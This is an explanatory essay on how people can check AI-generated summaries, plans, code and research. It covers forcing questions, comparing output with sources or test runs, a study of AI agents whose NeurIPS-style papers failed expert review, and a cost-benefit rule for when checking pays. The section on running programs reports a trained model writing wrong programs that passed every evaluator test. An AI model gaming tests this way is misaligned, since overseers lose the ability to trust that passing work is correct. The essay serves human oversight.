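Telling people to ignore how hard it was to think of alternatives can make them overcorrect. The day before the 2000 US presidential election, one group of participants predicted, on average, that Al Gore would win the popular vote by 4.7 points. After Gore conceded, they listed twelve ways he could have won, and the experimenters suggested that any difficulty in doing so came from not knowing enough about politics. The participants then remembered predicting an average lead of 7.5 points.

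A reviewer should look for two or three specific ways a summary could be wrong, then stop looking and check those. She can also ask a colleague for objections. Schwarz and colleagues cite a study in which people who only read someone else's arguments were more persuaded by a long list than a short one, presumably because they did not have to come up with the arguments themselves. A model can also write objections, but it will do so as readily for a correct summary as for a wrong one.

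General instructions to look for contrary evidence may not be enough. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* reports an experiment in which 293 people judged the guilt of a suspect who was innocent. Encouraging them to try to disprove their own beliefs did not make their judgements more accurate, perhaps because the instruction was too brief.

More specific questions may work better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Questions about a plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. Participants found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed, but those questions reduced over-reliance less. Asking both kinds of question had no clear advantage.

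### Checking against something outside the text

All of these procedures still rely on a person's judgment of the text. A stronger check compares the text with something that does not depend on how well the model writes, such as a source, the result of running the program, or an event the text predicts.

Asking the model again doesn't verify its answer. *Judge first, then ask* describes an analysis of 4,339 prompts that 72 consultants gave GPT-4 while working on a business problem. When the consultants checked its facts or challenged it, its replies often contained apologies, corrections and more supporting analysis, but reached the same conclusion.

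Links to sources help only if somebody opens them. Sun notes that in Kim's experiment, people who got answers with sources were more confident in their own answers, even though the AI did not explain how the sources supported its claims. A reviewer should find the passage that supports each claim, because even a real decision may be quite different from the generated summary of it.

Running a program tests only the cases someone tries. Wen's trained model wrote wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators had thought of, so evaluators should write tests before seeing the program and include unusual inputs. Outcomes are harder to dispute, but they may take years, and one success can be luck. A firm that uses a model to predict the results of appeals should record many of the predictions in advance and compare their accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as always predicting that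 the appeal will fail.

### Two papers that failed expert review

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on work whose quality people couldn't settle by checking a readily available source or running the output. They asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model had changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and additional computing power. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

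The agents did all the engineering, including fixing faulty rented computers and running hundreds of experiments, and produced two complete papers with code to reproduce the results. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind could work, which its grader called "a huge leap". A reviewer who only reran the code would have missed this error, because it was in what the agent inferred from its results.

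The graders had spent months on the same questions, so they knew what a good answer might involve and could recognise a weak experiment. But they also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. They were co-authors of the evaluation, and some of its lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed these possible biases and released the expert reviews. Bias probably doesn't explain both rejections, given the low scores and specific criticisms, but it may have affected how harsh the reviews were.

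The agents also used AI reviewers. One, which was shown only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the experts' objections but mixed them with minor ones, and it mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that it might have rejected anything. Both papers were bad, so the experiment measured how often it accepted bad papers but not how often it would accept good ones. Including the researchers' own papers, without names, would have tested whether it could recognise better work. Giving the same set of papers to outside experts would have addressed the graders' possible bias.

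Kirgis and colleagues' results are good evidence that finished-looking research can fail expert review, but two papers are weak evidence of how often AI research fails in general. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, and they plan to test more papers with newer models.

### Which outputs are worth checking

Expert grading of this kind takes days per paper, which is why Kirgis and colleagues studied only two. Most generated text doesn't justify that much work. Let w be the probability that an output is wrong, s the share of errors that a check would catch, L the loss from acting on a wrong output, and C the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if:

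w × s × L > C

About 20% of the summaries that the firm's reviewers approved were wrong. If a ten-minute comparison with the decision catches 90% of errors, it is worth doing whenever a wrong summary would lose the firm more than about 56 minutes of work. If only 2% were wrong, the firm would have to lose more than about nine hours. At either error rate, the comparison is clearly worth doing for a summary that a lawyer will cite in court, but it may not be for one that helps her decide which cases to read first.

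By the same calculation, checking is more worthwhile for text that many people will reuse, such as a standard contract, because L then includes every copy. It is also more worthwhile early in a long task, before anyone builds on a mistake. For large numbers of low-risk outputs, the firm can check a random sample, then check more if it finds too many errors.

A reviewer can use her doubts to choose what to check, but she shouldn't reject a text on doubt alone. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice had been right in about two thirds of those cases. More detailed interfaces changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad. If the answer is easy to look up, a reviewer who doubts a claim can check it instead of guessing.

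People may also stop checking when it becomes tedious. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across many kinds of tasks. In Buçinca's experiment, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The firm should therefore make important checks mandatory, for example by asking for the page of the decision that supports each claim. It should also keep planting errors to see whether reviewers still catch them.
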